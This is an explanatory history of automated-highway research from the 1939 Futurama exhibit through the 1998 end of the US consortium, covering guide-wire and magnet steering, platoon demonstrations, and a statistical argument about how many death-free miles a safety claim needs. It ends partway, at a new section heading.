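# Automated highways, 1939 to 1998: why the promises stalled and what that implies for AI safety claims

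## What was an automated highway, and what was tried before 1990?

An automated highway is a road on which equipped vehicles steer, accelerate and brake without the driver, usually with help from equipment in or beside the road. From the late 1930s to the 1990s, carmakers, universities and governments in the United States, Europe and Japan designed such roads and built cars to run on them, but nobody opened a public network. The largest American program lost its federal funding in 1998. Its sponsors, like earlier ones, had said that automated roads would be safer than human driving. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now make safety promises too, and the history of automated highways is one guide to how far to trust them.

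### The car's share of the work and the road's

Automatic driving requires both lateral control, which keeps the car in its lane, and longitudinal control, which sets its speed and its distance from the car ahead. Engineers used "hands-off, feet-off" to describe driving with both automated. Parsons and Zhang's *Lateral Guidance System Requirements Definition* (1988), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, divides steering into three parts: a reference that marks the vehicle's path, a sensor that detects the reference, and a controller that turns the wheels in response. On a railway, the rails are the reference, and the flanged wheels both sense it and steer. An automated highway needs a substitute for the rails that still lets cars change lanes and exit.

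Designs for automated highways differed in how much of the work the road did, which greatly affected cost. *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), a Transportation Research Board review for the US Department of Transportation, compared several arrangements. At one extreme, the car carries all its own sensors and computers and drives among ordinary cars, which is called mixed traffic. Highway agencies pay little for this and car buyers pay a lot. Because human drivers are unpredictable, the automated cars probably cannot run fast or close together. At the other extreme, the road helps control the cars, which use a dedicated lane reserved for automated vehicles. Fences, barriers or medians keep out other traffic, animals and debris. The review committee expected large gains in traffic flow only where manually driven cars were excluded, but a dedicated lane means building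 a new lane or taking one away from existing drivers.

Those gains depended largely on platoons, lines of automated vehicles driven close together under common control. *The Dream of an Automated Highway* (Ferlis, 2007), in the Federal Highway Administration's magazine, describes a 1997 demonstration in which eight cars traveled 6.5 meters apart at nearly 105 kilometers per hour. A car at that speed covers the gap in about 0.22 seconds, less time than a person needs to notice a brake light and press the pedal, so the cars have to brake together on an electronic command.

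Engineers wanted platoons because they would let a lane carry more cars. If each car is 5 meters long and human drivers leave 50 meters between cars, a lane moving at 105 kilometers per hour carries about 1,900 cars an hour. If the cars instead travel at the same speed in platoons of eight, with 6.5 meters between cars and 60 meters between platoons, the lane carries about 5,800. That is close to the usual claim, which Ferlis repeats, of two to three times the normal flow. But one failure in a platoon can involve many cars. The Transportation Research Board's committee warned of multiple-vehicle crashes with catastrophic consequences, and thought that platoons might need safety methods like those of air travel.

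### Why the guidance went into the road

A driver on an ordinary road recognizes pedestrians, debris and the intentions of other drivers, but no machine of the 1950s could do any of this. *The United States Department of Transportation Status Report on the Automated Highway* (Lay, McHale and Stevens, 1996) described the computers of that decade as "unreliable vacuum tube-based behemoths" that needed large air-conditioned rooms, so they could not be carried in a car. Ferlis explains that engineers therefore simplified the road so that the control system had to handle only known problems: staying in the lane, following the car ahead, and returning control to the driver at the exit.

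Microprocessors became generally available in the early 1970s, and from then on the computer could travel with the vehicle, but computer vision improved more slowly. Stanford University researchers had built camera-guided robots in the 1960s, according to Bunk's *The 100-Year History of Self-Driving Vehicles*, but these followed white lines in highly controlled experiments. As late as 1988, Parsons and Zhang rejected forward-looking optical guidance for California's freeways because bad weather degraded it, it could not see past a large vehicle or around a sharp curve, and it needed very fast processing on board. A buried wire works in fog, snow and darkness, and the receiver that follows it is simple.

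### Futurama and the guide wire

An automated highway program could demonstrate its idea in a model, on a test track, on a public road with no other traffic, or among ordinary drivers. Almost none of the work before 1990 was demonstrated among ordinary drivers.

General Motors first presented the automated highway as a scale model, in its Futurama exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair in New York. Norman Bel Geddes designed the exhibit to show America as it might look in 1960. According to the Computer History Museum's *Where to?*, visitors rode a third of a mile around the model, which covered 35,738 square feet. Cars on its superhighways would take curves at up to 50 miles per hour and keep safe distances by what the exhibit called "automatic radio control". The designers also imagined dispatchers in a control tower directing tens of thousands of vehicles by radio. The fair drew nearly 45 million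 people. No full-sized car drove itself there, and General Motors did not explain how one would.

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) built the first working hardware. In 1953 a team under Vladimir Zworykin, a pioneer of television, steered a miniature car along wires laid on a laboratory floor in Princeton, New Jersey. Leland Hancock, a traffic engineer in Nebraska's Department of Roads, noticed a magazine feature about the car, and the state buried a full-sized version of the wiring in a new highway intersection outside Lincoln. On October 10, 1957, nearly 100 officials, carmakers' representatives and reporters watched cars run over a 400-foot strip of public highway. RCA's own account of the test appears in Mechanix Illustrated's *Electronic Highway of the Future*, from January 1958.

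The Lincoln installation had separate systems for spacing and steering. For spacing, rectangular loops of wire, 6 feet by 20, lay in the pavement at intervals slightly longer than a car. A vehicle passing over a loop changed the current in it, and a roadside circuit then switched on an antenna beneath the road behind the vehicle. Each car therefore trailed a radio signal that a receiver in the next car could pick up. For steering, a cable ran down the center of the lane.

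Almost every program of the next twenty years used some form of that cable. It carries an alternating current, which surrounds it with a magnetic field, and the car has a sensing coil on each side of its front end. Let $I$ be the current, $h$ the height of the coils above the cable, and $a$ the distance of each coil from the car's centerline. In the simplest design each coil picks up the horizontal part of the field, which is proportional to $Ih/(h^2+d^2)$, where $d$ is the coil's sideways distance from the cable. When the car is centered, $d=a$ for both coils and their signals match. If the car drifts sideways by a small distance $y$, one coil is at $a-y$ and the other at $a+y$, and the difference between the signals is roughly

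$$S \approx kI\,\frac{4ah}{(h^2+a^2)^2}\,y$$

where $k$ depends on the coils and the frequency. The sign of $S$ gives the direction of the drift and its size gives the distance. A motor on the steering gear turns the wheels until $S$ returns to zero.

Because $S$ is proportional to $I$, a change in the current makes the car respond too strongly or too weakly to the same drift. A regulated supply or an automatic gain control corrects this. Steel reinforcing bars are a worse problem because they distort the field, so the point where the two signals balance no longer lies above the cable. Parsons and Zhang reported tests in which gain-controlled steering worked reasonably well where the reinforcement lay symmetrically across the road and failed completely where it did not. One remedy used a row of 20 coils across the front of the car, riding about 6 inches above the steel, which was awkward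 in practice. A single fault could also disable the whole route, and moving the line meant sawing a new groove in the road.

At Lincoln the driver, not the cable, steered the car. The difference signal only moved a needle on a meter, and buzzers and lights stood in for the brakes. RCA nonetheless concluded that the system could grow "without major technical complications" into a fully automatic one, which was a large claim to base on a 400-foot test with a driver at the wheel.

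General Motors went further on the vehicle side. In the 1950s its engineers ran preliminary tests of cars with radio and mechanical control of steering and speed, and the company's own history, General Motors' *Automated Highway System Demo '97* (1997), records a demonstration of an electric guide-wire highway in 1958. Infostory's *Self-Driving Cars Just Around the Corner* (2016) reproduces a reporter's account, apparently from 1960, of a ride in an automatic car that nearly crashed before the demonstrator braked with his foot. The demonstrator thought afterwards that he had forgotten to flip a switch. Bunk's history puts the price of guided highways at up to $200,000 per lane-mile, and neither company took the system beyond demonstrations.

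### Britain's cable under the motorway

Britain's government-run Road Research Laboratory began working on cable guidance in 1960. It modified a Citroën DS19 because the car's hydraulic power steering was easy to adapt, according to the Science Museum's *Citroen type DS19 automatically guided motor car*. The cable carried a 5-kilohertz current, according to the laboratory's report, *The automatic steering of vehicles* (Cardew, 1970). At a public showing in Crowthorne, Berkshire, in May 1961, the cable lay three inches below the track. The driver, K. H. F. Cardew, read a newspaper while the car steered, though he still worked the gears and pedals and the car weaved slightly (*Test Of Robot Car*, The Press, 1961). *Self-guided cars* (Rooney, 2009), a Science Museum curator's account, gives a top speed of 80 miles per hour on the 2.5-mile track, including its curves. Rooney also found a report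 in which the laboratory anticipated the automation of all vehicles on all major British roads by 2010.

The engineers then laid 9 miles of cable under the new M4 motorway near Reading for longer trials, but abandoned it when the road opened to the public. The British cars never came closer to ordinary traffic than that. The laboratory later fitted the system to a single-decker bus and added automatic speed control, with commands sent through the cable. Commercial Motor's *A step nearer for dual mode buses* reported a conversion cost of under £1,000 per vehicle. The plan was for drivers to steer the buses on ordinary streets and for the cable to guide them on reserved tracks. Buses turned out to be a more practical use than cars, and Parsons and Zhang noted that wire-guided buses were operating in Europe by 1988.

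### Ohio State and the studies of the 1970s

The longest-running American program before the 1980s was at Ohio State University. *Automated highway studies at the Ohio State University* (Fenton and Mayhan, 1991) dates it from 1964 to 1980. Robert Fenton and his colleagues worked on steering, speed control, and how close together automated cars could safely travel, a question that demonstrations had mostly ignored. The Federal Highway Administration funded the work in the 1970s.

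The group studied two approaches to speed control. In a synchronous system, a central controller gives every car a moving slot to keep to. In an asynchronous system, each car adjusts to the vehicle ahead. Lay and colleagues reported that field tests of both succeeded, and that an Ohio State car changed lanes automatically at speeds up to 77 miles per hour. This was an advance on Lincoln, where nothing in the car moved by itself. The researchers also tried to replace the powered cable with a side-looking radar that measured the distance to a reflecting wall beside the lane. Parsons and Zhang objected that each lane would need its own wall, which could not work at intersections and interchanges.

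By then, federal interest had widened from the car to the network. In 1966 the Federal Railroad Administration began a study of the Northeast Corridor that considered an automated highway as a way to relieve congestion. Other researchers proposed carrying ordinary cars on automated pallets along a guideway. Based on forecasts of demand and cost, the research company Calspan judged in 1976 and 1977 that automated highways were feasible and better value than adding freeway lanes.

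General Motors carried out the most ambitious of these studies in the late 1970s and early 1980s, with money from the Department of Transportation. Its engineers compared designs for deployment between 1990 and 2000 on energy use, reliability, the institutions needed to run the system, and whether automation could arrive in stages. They recommended a "smart" vehicle with its own power supply on a passive guideway, meaning a road with little or no active equipment. This reversed the 1957 approach, which put most of the ingenuity in the pavement. *An overview of systems studies of automated highway systems* (Bender, 1991), which summarized the work for General Motors, said the study had looked for designs that would minimize disruption and cost to existing highways. These were paper studies, so the projected benefits in capacity and safety were calculations. Federal funding for the effort stopped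 in 1980, well before anyone could build the recommended system.

### California's PATH program

Research resumed in California, where the state transportation department (Caltrans) and the University of California founded the Program on Advanced Technology for the Highway (PATH) in 1986 (Fishelson and Moura 2025, a report to Caltrans). Shladover (2007), in *PATH at 20*, calls it the first North American research program devoted to what are now called intelligent transportation systems. Its purpose was narrower than Futurama's, as Caltrans wanted the busiest urban freeways to carry more traffic. PATH studied vehicle automation alongside navigation and ways to power electric vehicles from the road.

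Parsons, who directed the program, and Zhang wrote their 1988 review to choose a steering reference for the program. They wanted one that was accurate, cheap, easy to repair and usable in all weather, and they wanted local faults to stay local. It also had to give the car information about the road's shape ahead. A car that detects a curve only on reaching it steers late, overshoots and corrects, and they doubted drivers would give up the wheel for a jerky ride.

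No existing system met every requirement on the list. The review found a row of separate magnetic markers set into the lane the most promising. Permanent magnets need no power, a damaged one affects guidance only at its own spot, and a crew can lay a temporary row around roadworks. Because the magnets carry no alternating current, they also avoid the trouble that reinforcing steel caused for wires. PATH had started developing magnetic guidance by 1988 (Tan, Huang and Zhang, 2014, *Field Operational Tests of Transit Vehicle Assist and Automation Technologies*) and later fitted it to cars, trucks, buses and snowplows.

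Early tests handled steering and spacing separately. Lay and colleagues reported that by the early 1990s PATH had run four-car platoons at highway speed with shorter gaps than normal. It had also steered a single car down a 480-meter test track in less than ideal conditions. Neither test put automated cars among ordinary drivers. In the same newsletter issue as Tan and colleagues, PATH researchers Christopher Nowakowski and Steven Shladover wrote that most testing of automated vehicles over the decades had taken place on test tracks or closed roads.

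### Japan and Europe turn to cameras

Japanese engineers started with cables too. Ito, Furumata and colleagues (1973), in *An Automatic Driving System of Automobiles by Guidance Cables*, reported a car that stayed within 20 millimeters of its course in steady running at 20 to 100 kilometers per hour. They meant to use it for driverless tests of automobiles. In 1977 the Mechanical Engineering Laboratory at Tsukuba instead used two video cameras to find street markings, with a car that ran at up to 30 kilometers per hour. The Personal Vehicle System, a government project that began in 1987, also used cameras. Its van had stereo cameras to see the road, a laser to measure the distance to obstacles, and ultrasound to sense guardrails. In 1991 Japan began feasibility studies for a successor, the Super Smart Vehicle System. Lay and colleagues described it as a very long-range project meant to avoid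 accidents and assist the driver as well as carry more traffic.

Europe's program was much larger. PROMETHEUS, the Programme for a European Traffic of Highest Efficiency and Unprecedented Safety, ran from 1987 to 1995 under EUREKA, an intergovernmental research network. Carmakers led it, and more than forty research establishments took part. Its budget is usually given as 749 million euros, which must be a later conversion because the euro did not exist until 1999. Much of the work was on aids for human drivers, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, lane-keeping support and radio links between cars.

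The work that came closest to a self-driving car needed no special road. By 1988, according to Parsons and Zhang, Ernst Dickmanns and his group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, working with Daimler-Benz, had driven a camera-guided vehicle at up to 60 miles per hour. To keep the computing feasible, their software analyzed only small windows of the picture along the edges of the road and compared them with a mathematical model of the road's shape and the vehicle's movement. In October 1994 two of their cars covered more than 1,000 kilometers in normal heavy traffic on a multi-lane highway near Paris, at up to 130 kilometers per hour. The cars followed other vehicles and changed lanes to pass, with people on board who sometimes intervened. The next year a Mercedes from the same group drove from Munich to Copenhagen and back, covering about 95 percent of the distance automatically. A person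 had to step in once every 9 kilometers on average.

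## What did the US program of the 1990s do, and how good was its evidence?

In October 1994, the same month two of Dickmanns's cars drove through heavy traffic near Paris, nine American organizations began work as the National Automated Highway System Consortium. They were to choose one automated highway design that the whole country could adopt, then build and test a prototype. The US Department of Transportation paid most of the cost and gave them seven years.

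### A law with a deadline

The program began with a few sentences in the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991, in which Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to develop "an automated highway and vehicle prototype" and set the goal of having a fully automated roadway or test track in operation by 1997. Congress also asked for research on human factors, meaning how people behave when they use the equipment, and for a system that owners could install in new and existing cars. It did not define a fully automated highway. The Department of Transportation decided that a demonstration would satisfy the 1997 deadline. According to the Transportation Research Board's 1998 review, the Department then added its own goal of specifying and testing, by 2002, a prototype on which all later automated highways would be based.

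The Department of Transportation pursued two approaches side by side for about five years. Its National Highway Traffic Safety Administration took the slower route, helping carmakers develop collision warnings and emergency braking, which they could sell one at a time and which might eventually add up to automatic driving. Its Federal Highway Administration ran the automated highway program, which aimed to settle on a complete system first.

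The 1991 act authorized more than $650 million over six years for intelligent transportation systems, but most of it was for things other than automated highways, such as traffic management, traveler information and electronic systems for trucks and buses. The Department gave automated highways about 10 percent of its research and development money for intelligent transportation. Ten percent of the full $650 million would be $65 million.

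The consortium's budget extended beyond the six years covered by the act. The Department planned to contribute about $20 million a year for seven years, and the members had to pay at least 20 percent of the total cost. In 1996 Lay and colleagues projected a total cost of about $202 million, of which the federal government would pay $160 million. Federal funding fell short of the plan in two of the first three years.

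Before the research started, the Department listed essential features to guide it. One was that automated highways would perform better than existing roads and vehicles in safety, traffic flow, comfort and environmental impact. An engineer may reasonably start from a requirement like that, but somebody then has to ask whether any design can meet it, and by when. The Transportation Research Board's committee concluded that the program had focused too little in its first phase on its central goal of choosing a national system in less than a decade.

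### The precursor studies

That first phase consisted mainly of the precursor studies, one-year analyses meant to find the main problems and risks. The Federal Highway Administration's *Precursor Systems Analyses of Automated Highway Systems* (1996) summarizes them. Fifteen teams shared $14.1 million and covered 16 subjects, from inspecting cars as they entered the automated lane to legal liability. At least three teams studied each subject, and the teams led by Calspan and Delco studied all 16. Lay and colleagues counted 55 participating organizations, including 14 state transportation departments. The teams used computer simulations, literature reviews, workshops and brainstorming sessions.

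They reported many challenges but no major "show stoppers". Lay and colleagues told Congress that this was the researchers' unanimous opinion. The challenges, though, were large:

- Obstacles in the road, such as animals and fallen cargo, were among the hardest problems. Suggestions ranged from sensors on vehicles and roadsides to severe fines for drivers whose loads fell off.
- Sensors, computers and brakes had to be extremely reliable or have backups, and nobody knew whether that was affordable. Double or triple equipment in each car would cost a lot. So would a continuous breakdown lane, and some cities had no room for one.
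- Highway agencies would not want to reserve a lane while few cars could use it, and car buyers would not want to pay for the equipment while no lane existed.
- State transportation departments would need new technical staff and larger maintenance budgets years before a system opened.

"No show stoppers" meant only that no team had found a reason why automated highways were impossible, which is weak evidence that they were practical. A year of analysis on paper could not settle whether an affordable obstacle detector could exist, so the teams were likely to find no fatal problem even if there was one. A project can also fail because of several problems that each look solvable on their own.

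Delco, Lockheed and the University of California's PATH program all worked on precursor studies and then became members of the consortium. The Department was therefore relying partly on organizations it would pay to continue the program when it asked whether the program should continue. This does not show that they biased their findings.

The studies probably came too late to stop the program. Federal Highway Administrator Rodney Slater announced the plan for a consortium in October 1993, just as the teams were getting started, and the Department invited applications that December. Officials saw interim results at a workshop in April 1994. The Department named the winner on October 7, but the teams didn't present their final results until November and delivered their reports early in 1995.

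### The consortium and its six milestones

General Motors led the winning group, which also included Delco Electronics, Hughes Electronics, Lockheed Martin, the engineering companies Bechtel and Parsons Brinckerhoff, California's transportation department, Carnegie Mellon University and PATH. It beat a group led by TRW, largely because it included a wider range of prominent organizations. The Department wanted the industries that would build and run automated highways to agree on a design early, so it sought members from each of them. It also joined the consortium.

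The Department set six milestones:

1. Set performance and design objectives.
2. Demonstrate technical feasibility in 1997.
3. Describe several workable designs.
4. Select the preferred design.
5. Test a prototype of the main functions.
6. Document the preferred design, with standards and a plan for introducing it.

Because of a deadline set by Congress, the consortium had to hold its public demonstration before it chose a design, so the cars that carried visitors in 1997 were not prototypes of a chosen system. The demonstration took about 15 percent of the consortium's spending over three years, and a much larger share of its attention as the date approached.

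Decisions required consensus. An oversight committee included the nine core members, nine representatives of outside participants and the Department. By 1997, more than 125 organizations had joined as associates. The Department required an outreach effort and encouraged a public relations program, so the consortium had to build support for automated highways while studying them.

### San Diego, August 1997

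Crews began laying magnets in Interstate 15 north of San Diego in July 1996 (The Auto Channel, *Nation's First Automated Highway System Demonstration Launched in San Diego*, 1996). The site was a 7.6-mile stretch of carpool lanes, separated from the main road by concrete barriers. The demonstration ran from August 7 to 10, 1997, and more than 500 officials, executives and other guests attended the opening (consortium press release in The Auto Channel, *NAHSC*, 1997). The Federal Highway Administration's *Automated Highway Systems Go Live at Demo '97* (1997) describes the passengers as transportation decision-makers, though members of the public could ride too.

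Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon described seven scenarios in *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (1997). They had built one of the two largest, and PATH led the other, the eight-car platoon.

The platoon used the magnetic markers that Parsons and Zhang had favored in 1988. The magnets were a meter apart according to the 1996 notice, 4 feet according to PATH, and 1.4 meters according to Thorpe and colleagues. Three magnetometers under each bumper measured how far the car was from the center of the lane. Installers could place each magnet with either pole facing up, so the row of magnets also carried a simple code for the curves ahead. This met the old requirement that a steering system have the road's shape in advance.

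California PATH's fact sheet *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways* explains how the cars in the platoon kept their distance. Each Buick measured the gap ahead by radar and received the speed and acceleration of the car in front and of the platoon's leader by radio, 50 times a second. The gaps stayed within 10 centimeters of the intended 6.5 meters at steady speed and within 20 centimeters while the cars sped up or slowed down. When the second car signaled to leave during the run, the platoon opened a space, the car moved to the next lane, and after about a mile it rejoined at the back.

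Carnegie Mellon's "free agents" were two sedans, a minivan and two city buses that used cameras to find the road and radar and laser sensors to detect other vehicles. They did not need magnets or a dedicated lane. In one run, a sedan moved over to let a faster minivan pass, steered around a plastic construction barrel, and radioed a warning to the vehicles behind it, which changed lanes before their own sensors detected the barrel. Later it stopped when obstacles blocked its lane.

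The other scenarios were smaller. Ohio State University's cars steered by radar-reflective tape, and Honda's switched between cameras and magnets. Toyota showed driver aids that could develop into full automation. Lockheed Martin checked the placement of the magnets, and Eaton Vorad showed radar cruise control and warnings for heavy trucks.

The demonstration worked, and one good run was enough to prove that these cars could do these things. The result was impressive for 1997, especially the tight spacing at highway speed. But the organizers had removed much of what makes driving hard. The carpool lanes had no ramps along the way, so the whole platoon started from a standstill and stopped together, whereas cars would join and leave an ordinary automated highway all the time. Carnegie Mellon's team arranged easy lane changes for the free agents and simulated the traffic that forced the sedan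 to stop. Its safety drivers could override every control, and the steering motors were weak enough for a person to overpower. The platoon did not demonstrate obstacle detection. PATH's approach was to keep obstacles off the road with barriers and load inspections.

California PATH and Thorpe and colleagues both disclosed these limits. PATH wrote that the platoon lacked some functions that an operating automated highway would need. The Federal Highway Administration had a broader official aim, saying in a passage quoted by LAist that the demonstration would show automated highways to be a "viable and practical option" for meeting travel demand, which four days on a closed lane could not do.

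They could not show the gain in traffic flow either, because a single platoon does not fill a highway, so the gain was still a calculation. California PATH cut the theoretical flow of eight-car platoons by 25 percent to leave room for cars entering and leaving, which gave about 4,300 vehicles an hour, roughly twice the flow of manual traffic. The consortium's computer models produced estimates for platoons ranging from 2,300 to 11,000 vehicles an hour, but they left out trucks and assumed that no cars entered or left between the two ends of the road.

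### What a flawless run can prove about safety

The demonstration tested feasibility, and its engineers did not present it as a measurement of safety. But the case for automated highways rested partly on safety, and a public ride without a crash looks like evidence that they are safe. A short calculation shows roughly how strong that evidence is.

Suppose that people die at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and that the deaths are independent of one another. The probability of seeing no deaths in $n$ miles is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. A run without deaths does not prove that $\lambda$ is zero. It does allow a tester to rule out rates so high that a run without deaths would have been unlikely. If "unlikely" means a probability below 5 percent, the highest rate that remains possible is the one for which

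$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the death rate after $n$ death-free miles. The number of miles is the exposure, the amount of travel over which one counts harm. To interpret the bound, one also needs a baseline, the existing performance to compare it with. The Transportation Research Board gave the American death rate in the 1990s as 1.7 per 100 million miles. Matching it would take

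$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.7 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 176 \text{ million death-free miles.}$$

The consortium's vehicles covered thousands of miles under automatic control, including preparations. The table below uses 10,000 miles for them, a generous figure. Its second row uses the roughly 500,000 miles that Thorpe and colleagues reported for automated trucks at WesTrack, a pavement test site in Nevada where trucks followed a buried cable around an oval. The last row uses the precursor studies' most optimistic safety estimate, an improvement of about 80 percent.

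| Death-free miles | Highest death rate still possible, per 100 million miles | Compared with 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | about 18,000 times higher |
| 500,000 | 600 | about 350 times higher |
| 176 million | 1.7 | equal |
| 880 million | 0.34 | 80 percent lower |

Human drivers would get through 10,000 miles without a death 99.98 percent of the time, and a system 100 times as deadly would do so about 98 percent of the time. The flawless days in San Diego therefore gave almost no evidence about whether automated driving was safer or more dangerous than human driving. Driving nonstop at 65 miles per hour, the eight Buicks would have needed almost 39 years to cover 176 million miles.

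The requirement was probably higher, because the figure of 1.7 covers all American roads and the first automated highways would have been urban freeways, which are much safer. The Transportation Research Board reported that urban interstates carried nearly 15 percent of travel but had only 5 percent of fatal crashes. If deaths followed the same pattern, the baseline would be about 0.6 per 100 million miles, and showing that an automated highway matched it would take around 500 million death-free miles.

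The formula also assumes that the test miles resemble later use and that the system stays the same. The carpool lanes had no ramps and no ordinary traffic, so they did not resemble later use. Any significant change to the software or the sensors would also have made the miles already driven weaker evidence. Since one platoon crash could kill several people, it would be better to count fatal crashes than deaths.

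Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). By then the American death rate was about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which raises the requirement to roughly 270 million miles without a death. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale, and that developers would also need other kinds of evidence.

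The consortium could have gathered some of that other evidence. Deaths are rare, but sensor faults, lost radio messages and takeovers by a safety driver are much more common, and a few thousand miles of driving can yield useful counts of them. The Transportation Research Board's committee wrote that the San Diego demonstration, as staged, was designed "more to display, rather than assess". It thought the preparations were a rare chance to learn how the technologies performed, and it urged the Department to have the record examined.

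### What the 1998 review found

The Department itself asked for the review, about three years into the consortium's work. The committee of fifteen experts in transportation, engineering and safety first met at the San Diego demonstration. While the committee was deliberating, the Department announced that it would withdraw the consortium's funding, and the committee agreed with that decision. The Department had told the consortium both to evaluate automated highways objectively and to build support for them. The committee's most serious criticism was that mixing these roles had affected the consortium's analyses and the conclusions it drew from them.

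Its best example is mixed traffic, in which automated cars share lanes with human drivers. The consortium's own assessments suggested that this would improve capacity and safety little, if at all. On the technical evidence, the consortium should have dropped the idea. It was reluctant to do so because many state officials disliked the cost and politics of dedicated lanes, and mixed traffic was the only option that avoided them. An evaluator would have reported plainly that mixed traffic, which officials could accept, offered few benefits, and that officials doubted they could build the dedicated lanes needed for large ones.

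The consortium reported that land-use experts at a two-day meeting had concluded that automated highways would have minimal impact on land use, but the committee found no such consensus in the draft report of the meeting. The consortium also held that automated highways would raise much the same legal liability and environmental problems as ordinary highways, a claim the committee called highly conjectural. The committee judged that the consortium's work tended throughout to "selectively emphasize findings that are favorable" to early deployment. The consortium did report some bad news, however. According to its own accounts, participants at a 1996 workshop in Minneapolis, called to compare designs, were more interested in whether automated highways were worthwhile at all.

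Human factors received little attention, although Congress had specifically asked for work on them. The Department had separately hired Honeywell to study drivers in a simulator, and Honeywell finished most of that work before the consortium started. The designs then changed, so the results no longer fitted them well.

The consortium had done little to find out what drivers would do when equipment failed, and this gap mattered for safety. Lay and colleagues reported an early Honeywell finding that drivers should not be expected to take over immediately in an emergency. Yet according to California PATH's fact sheet, the system would tell the driver to intervene if the car's steering, throttle or brake equipment failed. The fact sheet also shows a PATH engineer reading a newspaper at nearly 40 miles per hour, much as Cardew had done at Crowthorne in 1961. PATH expected such failures to be rare,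 but a driver reading a newspaper 6.5 meters behind the next car would be a poor backup for failed brakes.

The committee found that the program had no outside reviewers, and it thought such reviewers could have caught problems like these early. The Department could not easily fill that role because it belonged to the consortium it oversaw and its managers took part in the daily work. A comparable federal partnership with carmakers to develop more fuel-efficient cars began in 1993 and had gone through three outside reviews by 1998.

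Not all of this was the consortium's fault, because Congress set the 1997 deadline and the Department prescribed the consensus process, the outreach and the double role. Richard Bishop, the government's program manager, and Rodney Lay argued for a consortium in a 1997 paper that the committee cites, saying that a lasting national partnership would give the research continuity, visibility and leadership. Thorpe and colleagues complained that Congress had demanded a demonstration in 1997 but provided no research money until 1995. This is roughly true of the consortium's work, but not of the precursor studies. The committee called the consortium "bold and innovative" and praised the engineering behind the demonstration.

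The review's members had about seven and a half months and did not examine the consortium's technical projects in detail. They wrote that they could not assess the findings comprehensively without more objective summaries of those projects. The review is therefore strong evidence of how the consortium reached its conclusions, but much weaker evidence of whether its engineering results were correct. Its members asked the Department to commission an independent evaluation of the technical work, including the San Diego data, and to publish the results.

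## How was safety promised, and who promised it?

In its 1998 review, the Transportation Research Board's committee wrote that General Motors engineers in the 1950s were after comfort and convenience. They pictured drivers reading the newspaper and drinking coffee on open freeways, and safety and capacity "had yet to be emphasized". If that is right, the safety promise was added later to a project conceived for other reasons. The committee's account fits General Motors's consumer advertising of the 1950s fairly well, but it does not fit what the company and its designer told the public in 1939 and 1940, or what engineers were writing by 1960.

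### "Safety with increased speed"

General Motors promised safety from the start. In the film of its 1939 Futurama exhibit, the narrator said the keynote of the 1960 motorway was "safety with increased speed". Leonard Evans, a former General Motors researcher, quoted the commentary in his talk *Predictions of how technology will impact traffic and safety* to show how little such predictions have changed.

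Norman Bel Geddes, the exhibit's designer, explained his reasoning in *Magic Motorways* (1940), where he wrote that the new roads would make collisions "impossible" and eliminate congestion completely. In a chapter titled "Eliminate the Human Factor in Driving", he observed that cars had improved every year while drivers had not. A driver needs about three-quarters of a second to react, so at 50 miles per hour the car covers 55 feet before the brakes come on and almost 200 feet before it stops. He argued that stricter driving tests would fail because even the best tenth of drivers have bad days, and that laws and signs would fail because drivers ignore them (he counted 6,760 signs between Jacksonville and Miami). Railways already had automatic signals that could stop a train if its engineer made a mistake. Since "human failure" caused nine accidents in ten, he concluded, cars and roads should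 have similar devices, compulsory for every car. He wrote that drivers in 1960 would still blunder, "but when they do, they are harmless."

This is the human-error argument, the inference that automation will prevent most crashes because drivers cause most of them. It was in print half a century before the consortium existed, and Bel Geddes did not invent the theme. *Safety Workers Recruit Science in Battle on Highway Fatalities*, a newspaper feature by Joseph LaBine apparently from the late 1930s, described engineers promising automatic gadgets that would remove the "human element" from cars, alongside a count of 39,700 road deaths in the previous year.

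*Magic Motorways* was Bel Geddes's own book, not a company statement, although he said it and the exhibit covered the same material. Much of the safety he described would have come from ordinary road design, such as barriers between lanes. His best measured result was for a mile of Chicago's Outer Drive, where a raised divider separated opposing traffic. Over four years, with people driving every car, it had one fatal accident per 40 million vehicle-miles, a fifth of the national rate. He had no evidence that automatic control would improve safety. Reviewers nonetheless focused on the cars that would drive themselves across the country in 24 hours, according to *Job 384, Magic Motorways Book, 1938-1956*, a page from the University of Texas at Austin's Bel Geddes archive.

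### Leisure for the public, safety for the engineers

The committee's description fits the 1950s better. Jameson Wetmore, a historian who had helped to draft parts of the 1998 review, collected much of the publicity in "Driving the Dream" (Automotive History Review, 2003). At its 1956 Motorama, a traveling show, General Motors screened a film in which an "electronic brain" directed its Firebird II. The real car had no automatic controls. In *Easy Street*, a 1961 company film, the driver leans back and lights a cigarette. A 1958 episode of the television program *Disneyland*, which the Portland Cement Association sponsored, showed a family relaxing together and passengers holding business conferences by television while electronics drove.

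RCA also put leisure first, but it made an unusually modest safety promise as well. In the January 1958 article that Mechanix Illustrated reprinted, the company said that the wire loops at Lincoln could improve safety at once, with no new equipment in cars. The loops would switch on a trail of roadside lights behind each vehicle, and Vladimir Zworykin expected these to prevent the pile-ups in fog that had caught as many as thirty cars at a time on the New Jersey Turnpike. RCA had specified a type of crash and a mechanism, and a trial on one highway with lights along it could have tested the promise.

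By 1960 the engineers were promising safety and capacity together. Keith Gardels of General Motors's research laboratories justified the work by citing greater highway capacity and "potential safety improvements through elimination of driver error". The same year James Hillier, a vice-president of RCA Laboratories, said the system could "vastly increase convenience and safety in driving" and multiply the traffic that highways could handle. A 1961 advertising campaign in Pennsylvania made a stronger, less qualified claim than the people who had built something. It told readers that the nation's best automotive and scientific brains predicted that accidents would someday be "eliminated completely".

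A 1960 demonstration shows the same gap. RCA's engineers brought a one-fortieth scale model to the Highway Research Board's annual meeting in Washington to show cars stopping automatically short of an obstacle. The model works perfectly on the surviving videotape, but Wetmore found a few transportation engineers who had been there and remembered the cars piling up on top of each other.

### From capacity to "no collisions"

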